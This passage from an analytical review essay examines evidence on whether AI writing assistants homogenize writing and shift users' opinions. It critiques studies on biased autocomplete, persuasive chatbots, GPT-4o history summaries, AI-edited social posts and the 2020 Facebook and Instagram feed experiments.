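Within each country, the three pairs of writers differ by 1, 1 and 2 points both before and after, an average of 1.33. A researcher who measures variety inside each country therefore finds no homogenization, while one who compares the nine pairs made up of one writer from each country finds that two thirds of the difference has gone. The opposite would have happened if the scores had become 2, 2, 2 and 8, 8, 8. Each country would have lost all its variety, but the gap between countries would still be 6 and a program could still identify each author's country.

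Something similar happened in the experiment with Indians and Americans. Indians who wrote alone used a less varied vocabulary than Americans did. With suggestions, their vocabulary became more varied and the difference between the countries almost disappeared. So lexical diversity rose in the group that gave up more of its style. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which individual LLM users came up with ideas as diverse as those of people without an LLM, but the ideas varied less across the group, a loss that users could not have noticed by looking at their own lists.

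### Better stories, and essays with fewer distinct points

Style, ideas and values are distinct, so evidence that people's style has converged doesn't establish that their values have. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review, similarly distinguishes between language, perspective and reasoning, and argues that models could narrow all three. But on perspective, many of the studies it cites test which opinions a model expresses when asked, and don't follow users to see what they believe later.

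Experiments with models that are now obsolete provide decent evidence that writing assistants narrow the range of ideas. In the best-known experiment, a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers received plot ideas from an AI model before writing a story. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), readers found the assisted stories more creative and more enjoyable, but those stories were more like one another. The review calls this a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the tool while the stories as a whole become less original.

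Padmakumar and He had found something similar for arguments a year earlier. They hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 essays on ten subjects, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to a list of key points. The overlap between essays on the same subject was 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. By one way of grouping similar points, 94% of the points in the unaided essays were distinct, against 88% in the essays written with InstructGPT.

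Both studies measured what people wrote while they had access to the tool. A writer may accept a model's plot or argument because it is good enough for a paid task, without coming to think that way.

A newer experiment is more relevant to values because it measured which side people took. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. They report that extensive use of the model raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9%.

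Of the 55 people randomly given access, 28 barely used the model to generate text, and some refused to use it at all. The 68.9% figure compares only the remaining heavy users with the people who had no access, so those two groups weren't formed by random assignment. Perhaps people with no firm view about money were happier to let a model write the essay, in which case many of their essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would preserve the random assignment and might show a much smaller effect.

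Even if the model did push essays towards neutrality, the writers may not have become more neutral themselves. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, though they were about as satisfied with them. The lower ratings suggest that heavy users could still tell that the text differed from what they would have written.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, where a change in text can affect a decision. They chose papers with one review that a detection program classed as human-written and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about one point higher and put less weight on clarity and significance. Because both reviews covered the same paper, differences in paper quality can't explain these results, but reviewers who break the conference's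 ban on AI-generated reviews may be more lenient, or less careful, to begin with.

### Has published writing become more uniform?

If writing assistants have this effect in experiments, it may also be visible in what people publish. Published texts can show whether writing is becoming more alike but, as with "delve", not whether the writers themselves have changed.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of this kind, covering 880,000 texts. According to a later review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, it shows that stylistic variety has fallen on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that LLM-written text makes it harder to infer an author's characteristics. Rewriting a text with a model mostly keeps its content but removes some signs of those characteristics. The fall in variety on Reddit is weaker evidence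 about models, because the users and topics there also change from year to year.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) applied the author-guessing measure to papers about language technology. They trained a model to tell from an abstract which of eight languages its authors had grown up with, counting American and British English separately. The model correctly classified 72.8% of abstracts from before 2016, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline therefore came before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Utami and Sasano suspect the cause was machine translation, which improved greatly around 2016.

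The small drop after 2022 is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out an effect of LLMs. With 400 abstracts per period, the margin of error for the change is about seven percentage points either way, so the true drop could be as large as eight points. To test the effect of models on these traces directly, Utami and Sasano also had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts. Their program then identified only 11% of the British ones, down from 56%, and misclassified more of the other groups as American. This is roughly an upper limit on the effect, since few researchers have a model rewrite every abstract in full.

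Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) report a result that partly contradicts the claim of homogenization. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, they analysed all 14,262 papers from the 44 conferences held between 1982 and 2026 by CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary within papers was about 19% more varied in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023, and they conclude that the conference's prose did not homogenize. This finding alone is weak evidence for that conclusion because, as the Indian essays showed, variety within a paper is different from variety between papers.

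Their better evidence is the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper. It stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. But the rise began three conferences before authors could have widely used ChatGPT, and it ended when use was probably at its highest. The number of papers also more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, and the share of them about AI changed.

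This measure is also easy to get wrong. An early version showed phrasing becoming less uniform in recent years. Kosch and colleagues then found that much of the shared phrasing was the publisher's copyright notice, which had been left in by mistake in 20 of the 25 papers they sampled from 2020.

### When the assistant is gone

To find out whether people themselves have changed, researchers have to take the tool away and ask for more writing. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, did this with 61 university students in a week-long experiment:

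1. On the first day, everyone worked alone on creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object.
2. For the next five days, 31 students did similar tasks with ChatGPT while the other 30 kept working alone.
3. On the seventh day, and again a month after the experiment, everyone worked alone.

Students who used ChatGPT produced ideas that raters found more novel and useful, but the ideas were also more alike. Once the students lost access, the quality of their ideas fell back to about the level of the control group, but their ideas remained more alike than the control group's. At the start, the average similarity between ideas was 0.35 among future ChatGPT users and 0.36 in the control group. A month after the experiment, it was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 in the control group.

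This is the kind of evidence needed to support the homogenization claim, and it suggests that some of the sameness a model introduces can persist after people stop using it. But it comes from a preprint with about 30 students per group, and a few students who happened to think alike could account for a good part of the gap. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In the text, the two groups' novelty scores did not differ significantly after a month, but in one of the tables they did.

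Even if the effect is real, it might have little to do with ChatGPT in particular. Five days of reading suggestions from any single source, such as a book of clever uses for household objects, might teach people the same few tricks. *AI and jobs* describes a possible example, a study of 52,000 chess players which found that AI feedback on their games made them better, but that they also converged on similar openings. Players normally make those moves without AI help. Chess programs don't encode views on topics such as Diwali or euthanasia, and their users converge at least partly because some openings are better than others.

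Padmakumar and He found that the passages people wrote themselves were no more alike when InstructGPT helped with the rest of the essay. By contrast, participants in Yakura and colleagues' guessing game kept using the chatbot's words after it was gone. This may be because people copy words more readily than arguments, but the tasks were so different that this explanation is mostly speculation.

### One company's choice, or everybody's?

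The experiment with Indians and Americans compares writing with GPT-4o to writing without assistance, so it can't by itself show that a value choice caused the results. They might come from a decision by OpenAI, from something most developers have in common, such as training data dominated by English, or from many people taking suggestions from the same source.

Models from different companies push writing in the same direction, which counts against blaming one company. Abdulhai and colleagues had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the essays only a little, and in many different directions. All three models made larger changes in a common direction, using fewer pronouns and many more adjectives. Of the three, Anthropic's model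 changed the essays least and OpenAI's most. Utami and Sasano found that models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba all made it harder to identify authors' native languages.

In both tests, models edit text and no person can reject the edits, so the results apply to the models and not to users. Similar outputs can still come from value choices, for example if every company trains its model to please raters who like polished, impersonal prose.

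A more useful comparison is between a base model and a version with further training, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama. If both versions make people's writing equally similar, the further training is not the cause. Padmakumar and He's experiment is close to this comparison. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the text in its essays and InstructGPT 32%, and writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. This is fairly good evidence that not all assistance homogenizes writing to the same degree. It also suggests that the difference comes from training on human feedback, which was also the main suspected cause of the overuse of "delve".

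This evidence isn't conclusive. The GPT-3 figure lies between the other two, so GPT-3 may have had a smaller effect that 300 essays were too few to detect. OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on example answers, and the two models may not have started from exactly the same base. Both models are long out of date, and *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few combinations of models, tasks and users. To identify which decision was responsible, a developer would have to tune one base model in several ways, for example with raters from different countries or with a reward for variety, and randomly assign writers to the versions.

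Changing only the instructions is much cheaper, and outsiders can do it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using ten AI personas to generate 300 plots for writers to draw on. The varied plots reduced the homogenization, which suggests that it came partly from giving everyone the same prompt. But participants wrote either with these plots or with none, so the comparison with uniform plots depends on the earlier experiment. A stronger test would randomly assign people to uniform or varied plots.

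*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) argues that if the amount of homogenization depends on the prompt, then the problem is how people use AI, not AI itself. This is true of a student who writes her own prompts, but much less true of autocomplete in an email program, where the company writes the prompt and the user never sees it. That prompt is part of the product's default behaviour, and the company could change it for everyone.

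Agarwal and colleagues came close to testing this. Before the experiment, they tried adding "Give American suggestions" to GPT-4o's instructions and found that, with or without the addition, it defaulted to Western examples and adapted once the text mentioned something Indian. So the model already behaved by default much as if it had been told to be American. They did not try the opposite, telling the model that the writer lives in India. If a random half of the Indian participants had used that version, any difference between the two halves would have been an effect of the default, because the model and the amount of assistance offered would have been the same. Having participants write another essay a month later, without suggestions, would have shown whether the effect lasted.

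## Experiments that change a chatbot's stance and measure opinions afterwards

To study effects on opinions, researchers randomly assign people to versions of the same model that take different stances, then ask them what they think. Agarwal and colleagues did not run this kind of test for cultural defaults. Most of the opinion experiments test stances far stronger than the defaults people normally encounter.

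### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 autocomplete assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

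The difference in opinion between people who used the two assistants is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which isolates the effect of the assistant's stance. The assistants moved people about equally far in opposite directions, so merely having an assistant probably had little effect on opinions here.

Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Their posts favored the assistant's side from the first sentence and did not favor it more in later sentences, which counts against the idea that its arguments gradually persuaded them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possible mechanism, in which people evaluate and build on the ideas that appear on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas.

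GPT-3 needed a lot of steering to produce this result. When Jakesch and colleagues put the hidden instruction only at the start, the suggestions switched to the writer's side once the writer had argued strongly for it, so they added a second one just before the writer's latest sentence. An assistant without this second instruction would presumably have less influence on people with firm views. The researchers had also picked a topic on which they expected few entrenched views.

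Several of the same researchers later tested harder topics in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, and *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were again unaware of the bias. An aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

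Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also influenced people more than reading ready-made arguments did. The effect of a stance therefore depends on the product that delivers it, so the same model may influence users by different amounts in a chatbot and in an email program.

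### GPT-4o's account of two obscure protests

In those experiments, the model was instructed to take a side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to default behaviour. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two historical events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the histories of people of color.

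Each participant read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

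| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the one for the default summaries is less secure. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect in each. If the summaries changed opinions on average, they must have changed them in at least one group, so either the groups were too small to reveal a real effect of this size or the overall result is partly due to chance.

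Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, and its summaries may differ from GPT-4o's in many ways besides politics. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions with each other is cleaner, and the gap between them is 0.31 points. The liberal version moved readers of every ideology, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

GPT-4o's liberal lean seems fairly well established. Its default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, even when the researchers dropped the instruction to act as a historian. They can't tell whether the lean came from a decision at OpenAI or from the training text.

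In Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell explains that the team chose obscure events because it would probably have found no effect if it had used the September 11 attacks. He calls the effects modest and says that nobody has tested whether they add up over many uses. People often ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics, so the result probably matters outside the laboratory, but it shouldn't be applied to abortion or immigration, where most people already have a view.

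### Models with orders to persuade

The largest effects come from models instructed to change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average condition. The researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

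Part of this effect comes from conversation itself, since talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word persuasive message it had written. When the researchers contacted people from the first of their three experiments again a month later, 36% or 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, depending on the set of conversations. This is good evidence that one conversation can still affect opinions a month later, but a single follow-up can't show whether the effect kept fading after that.

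Comparing two versions of GPT-4o gives a rare estimate of how much a developer's training decisions can change users' opinions. When instructed to persuade, the March 2025 version moved people's opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in size and attribute the gap to later training. The gap reflects persuasive skill rather than stance, because the newer version argued for assigned positions. The newer version's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In general, the most persuasive models made the most checkable claims per conversation and tended to get more of them wrong.

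*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with real campaign advertising. In the first experiment, some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. Their support for the policy was 20 percentage points higher than that of people who watched an unrelated video. A short video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points. Among the models, which came from four companies, the effect ranged from 18.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

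On this issue, whether the model argued at all mattered much more than which company had made it. The researchers told the models to argue, and every model complied. Allowing this is still a value choice by the developer, which could train its model to refuse such orders, but it is a different choice from giving the model a political lean.

### People who look things up

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this more ordinary case in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research two political topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements before and after the research.

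Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The chatbot groups improved by 0.02 more than the search group, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. This is weaker evidence of equality than the paper's title suggests. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as practically zero. They count it as evidence of equality that their interval contains that whole range, but the usual test requires the range to contain the whole interval. Their interval extends to a difference of 0.13, which is half the improvement from doing research.

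Participants' political views also became more progressive on the topics they researched, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search. This suggests that most of the shift came from researching the topic, whichever tool they used. If the researchers had followed only the chatbot users, they might easily have attributed the shift to the chatbots' political lean.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This result may still be compatible with the large effects of persuasion. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the researchers report the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones. If half the participants heard arguments for one side and half for the other, the effects could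 have cancelled out in that measure.

The two projects also use different counterfactuals. Luettgau and colleagues compare a chatbot with another way of finding information, while Hackenburg and colleagues compare a persuasive conversation with no conversation. Any source that supplied many one-sided facts might therefore have produced some of the 9.4 points.

This is one reason to treat the persuasion results as close to an upper bound on the effect of a single conversation, at least with models from early 2025. The model argued for one side throughout, and the other side came up only if the participant raised it. The researchers paid people to take part, then asked them about the exact proposition the model had just defended. None of these conditions applies when someone asks ChatGPT how a new immigration law works. The figure isn't a strict limit, since a chatbot that someone has relied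 on for a year may have more influence than an unfamiliar one in a survey. But a lean in a model's default answers would usually move people by much less than nine points.

### When a model edits what people tell each other

Chatbots can also influence people who never talk to them. LinkedIn, for example, offered an AI feature to improve users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. They then used software to score how far each text was for or against its topic, from 0 to 1.

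The models shifted the posts anyway, mostly in the same directions. For example, they made posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. Google's Gemma 3 shifted Twitter posts in favour of every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may reflect a tendency to make any post sound more positive rather than a political leaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the model families resemble each other because they learned from largely the same internet text.

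A model's stated opinions only roughly predict its edits. The two were moderately correlated (0.41), but the models edited posts against atheism even though they expressed a favourable view of it when asked. An audit that only asks a model for its opinions could miss this.

To see what such edits might do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. In each round, every person's opinion becomes a mixture of where they started and what they read:

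new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read.

The number λ measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, an AI system turns a post that expresses opinion x into one that expresses

mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the opinion that the system leaves unchanged and m is the weight it keeps on the author's own opinion. Suppose everyone starts at 0.40, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8.

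1. The AI system edits posts at 0.40 so that they read as 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. The one-off bias is 0.04.
2. People read these posts and move to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428.
3. Their next posts start from 0.428, and the system edits them up to about 0.465. Readers move to about 0.446.
4. The steps get smaller, and opinions settle at about 0.476.

The final shift is 0.076, almost twice the one-off bias. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the multiplier is

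(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)),

which here is 0.7 / 0.37, or 1.9. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, with 60% of users letting Gemma 3 edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple version, a multiplier that large would require people to give their own starting opinion no more than about a tenth of the weight, so it is best to treat 8.9 as an extreme case.

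These simulations modeled opinion change rather than measuring it in people. The researchers took the network and the edits from real data but assigned the starting opinions at random. They also assumed that readers take edited posts at face value and hear about the topic nowhere else. The edits are good evidence that models alter what people appear to say, but the multiplier is only an estimate of what could follow if people respond as the researchers assumed.

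Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a slant in Grok's explanations of abortion posts to one of its instructions. X has a feature in which Grok explains other people's posts, and it publishes the instructions behind the feature. The researchers ran these instructions on 39 pro-life and 39 pro-choice posts, and Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts more often, by about 24 percentage points. They then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. The guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is close to ideal evidence that a value choice changed a model's outputs, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds about abortion.

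### From an experiment to a whole country

To estimate how much a stance might move public opinion, one can multiply its immediate effect by the share of the effect that lasts and the share of the public that meets it. With an effect of 3 points on a 100-point scale, 40% of it left after a month, and a quarter of the public exposed, the average opinion in the country moves by

3 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.3 points.

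These inputs are all uncertain. Three points is a plausible effect for a default lean, since GPT-4o's default history summaries moved readers by 0.10 on a scale four points wide, or 2.5 points out of 100. The 40% figure comes from people who had argued with a persuasive model, and the effect of a milder influence may fade faster or slower.

Surveys give different figures for the last number because their questions differ. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, from September 2025, 24% of US adults said they used these models at least once a week to inform themselves about politics, and 53% said they never did. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, with data from August 2025, 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* has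 the newest data, from February 2026, when 13% of adults said they used chatbots for news. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for political information relevant to their vote before the 2024 election. A quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate for political use in general but too high for news.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from Pew's 13%, the changes are invented to show how much each one matters.

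| What changes | Calculation | Shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Only 13% of the public is exposed | 3 × 0.40 × 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Only one user in five raises the issue | 3 × 0.40 × 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A third of users meet an equally strong opposite stance | 0.30 × (2/3 − 1/3) | 0.10 |
| Non-users move a tenth as far as users | 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.75 | 0.39 |
| A conversation every month for a year, and each effect keeps fading | 2 × 0.25 | 0.50 |
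| The same, but what is left after a month is permanent | 12 × 1.2 × 0.25 | 3.60 |

Repetition makes by far the largest difference. A single conversation leaves 1.2 points after a month. If that remainder shrinks by the same proportion every month, someone who has one such conversation a month never retains more than about 2 points between conversations. If the remainder is permanent, a year of monthly conversations leaves 14.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up fits both patterns, because they measured persistence only once. The 14.4-point estimate is probably too high, since the twelfth conversation is unlikely to be as persuasive as the first. Researchers could narrow the range by exposing people to the same stance repeatedly and surveying them several times afterwards.

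Spillovers would raise the estimate, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites early evidence that an AI system's influence carries over into later conversations between people. That evidence so far concerns language and shared attention more than political opinions. Opposing messages would lower the estimate, particularly if people choose chatbots that suit their politics. But not all opposing messages should be subtracted, because participants in the follow-up had already been exposed to the usual news and arguments for a month.

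Paid studies probably overstate how much attention people give to a political conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a long, fact-heavy discussion outside a survey. With autocomplete, however, inattention may increase the model's influence. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who finished their posts in under 160 seconds wrote more in line with the assistant's opinion than those who took four to six minutes. Someone writing a quick reply at work may therefore let more of a model's opinion into the text than a careful participant would, although the researchers don't report whether hurried writers also changed their minds more.

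## The Facebook, Instagram and X feed experiments: what short trials of a medium miss

Most of the opinion experiments described so far measured the effect of a single sitting in a paid study. On social media, researchers have changed what people saw in their own feeds for weeks or months. A feed is the stream of posts users see when they open the app, usually ordered by the company's algorithm. That ordering resembles a chatbot's default behaviour, because the company could have chosen differently and most users leave the setting alone. The trials greatly changed what people saw but mostly changed their opinions little or not at all. How much we can conclude about a whole society from these results depends on what such trials can detect.

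### Three experiments during the 2020 US election

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to work with a team of academics to run experiments on consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, Meta did not pay them, and it could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from late September to late December. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. They spent much less time on the platforms, according to the science news service Scimex. Their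 political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy for echo chambers in a study of 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For about half of them, Facebook ranked posts lower in the feed if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources that lean neither way filled more of the freed space.

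Nyhan and colleagues then measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was at most 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. The eighth estimate, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 and less precise.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of leaving the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Because both groups were paid to leave for the first week, the comparison covers the remaining five.

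People who left Facebook took part in politics less, by 0.167 standard deviations, mostly because they posted and signed petitions online less often. They also knew less about recent news. Their affective polarization was 0.031 standard deviations lower, and their reported votes shifted away from Donald Trump by an amount that would correspond to about 1.2 percentage points of the two-party vote. Neither of these last two effects was significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes.

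These are effects of replacing Facebook with whatever people did instead. Participants who let the researchers track their apps spent about eight more minutes a day on other social media, such as YouTube and Twitter, and two more on Instagram. If those apps affect polarization the way Facebook does, these results would show only part of Facebook's effect.

### Meta changed the algorithm halfway through

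The comparison in Guess and colleagues' trial was also less stable than readers might have thought. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group used that feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and some readers took this as a finding about Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

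Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose the control group saw 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 that chronological users saw, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the control group's number by 24% throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have shown that group about 78, a gap of 22%. But the changes could have affected only about the last seven of the trial's thirteen weeks, so the gap under the ordinary algorithm would more plausibly have been about a third.

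That figure is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% also comes from comparing Facebook before and after the election, and users may have been sharing different news in the two periods anyway.

In their paper, Guess and colleagues had fairly acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not learn from this caveat that the actual algorithm changed during the trial. Because the random assignment still holds, the trial remains a valid comparison between a chronological feed and the mixture of algorithms Facebook used that autumn. The dispute also provides no evidence that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes.

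Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew about a study could therefore improve its product until the study ended.

### Effects that take years

Even with a perfectly stable control group, a trial lasting five weeks to three months could miss a slow effect. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If Facebook's feed had caused all of that growth in recent years, it would have added about 0.005 standard deviations in three months. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues' trial could reliably detect was 0.019, nearly four times as large. The trial also removed only about a third of people's like-minded content. It could therefore have found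 no effect even if the feed were responsible for the whole national trend.

An effect can also change direction over time. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare these trials to a two-week study of people who quit smoking. The quitters would be irritable and gain weight, so a careless reader might conclude that smoking is good for people.

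### Habits from before the trial

All of Meta's participants already used the platforms, many of them for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of the language-learning app Duolingo. If researchers made long-time users stop for a week, the users would still speak about as well as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, somebody who became hostile to the other party through years on Facebook may stay hostile after leaving it. This is called hysteresis, where removing a cause doesn't return things to where they started.

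Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use, and that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it. They chose to remove it for ethical reasons. They found no evidence that the effects differed by how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against the importance of old habits, since even someone who had joined three years before the trial had had plenty of time to form them.

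### Friends in the control group

Spillovers are especially hard to avoid on a social network. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm, and users in the control group hear from friends whose feeds the researchers changed.

To see how much this can matter, imagine that a new feed moves a user's view by one point directly, and that everyone also moves by three quarters of the average shift among their friends:

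shift = direct effect + 0.75 × average shift among friends.

The researchers give the new feed to a random 1% of users. If everybody has many friends, the friends' average shift is about the same as the average shift in the whole population. Call it m. Then

m = 0.01 × 1 + 0.75m, so m = 0.04.

Users in the control group move by 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 points and treated users move by 1.03, so the researchers correctly report a difference of one point. But if the company gives everyone the new feed, the average movement m becomes 1 + 0.75m, so everyone moves by four points.

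| Users with the new feed | Shift among treated users | Shift among control users | Difference between the groups | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 4.00 | – | – | 4.00 |

Treating half of all users doesn't solve the problem, because the control group then moves by 1.5 points and the groups still differ by one point. Researchers would have to assign whole circles of friends to one feed or the other, and they would need many circles. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media trial that has done this.

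The four points would also take a while to appear. If friends influence one another once a week, everyone has moved by 1 point after the first week, 1.75 after the second and 3.6 after the eighth.

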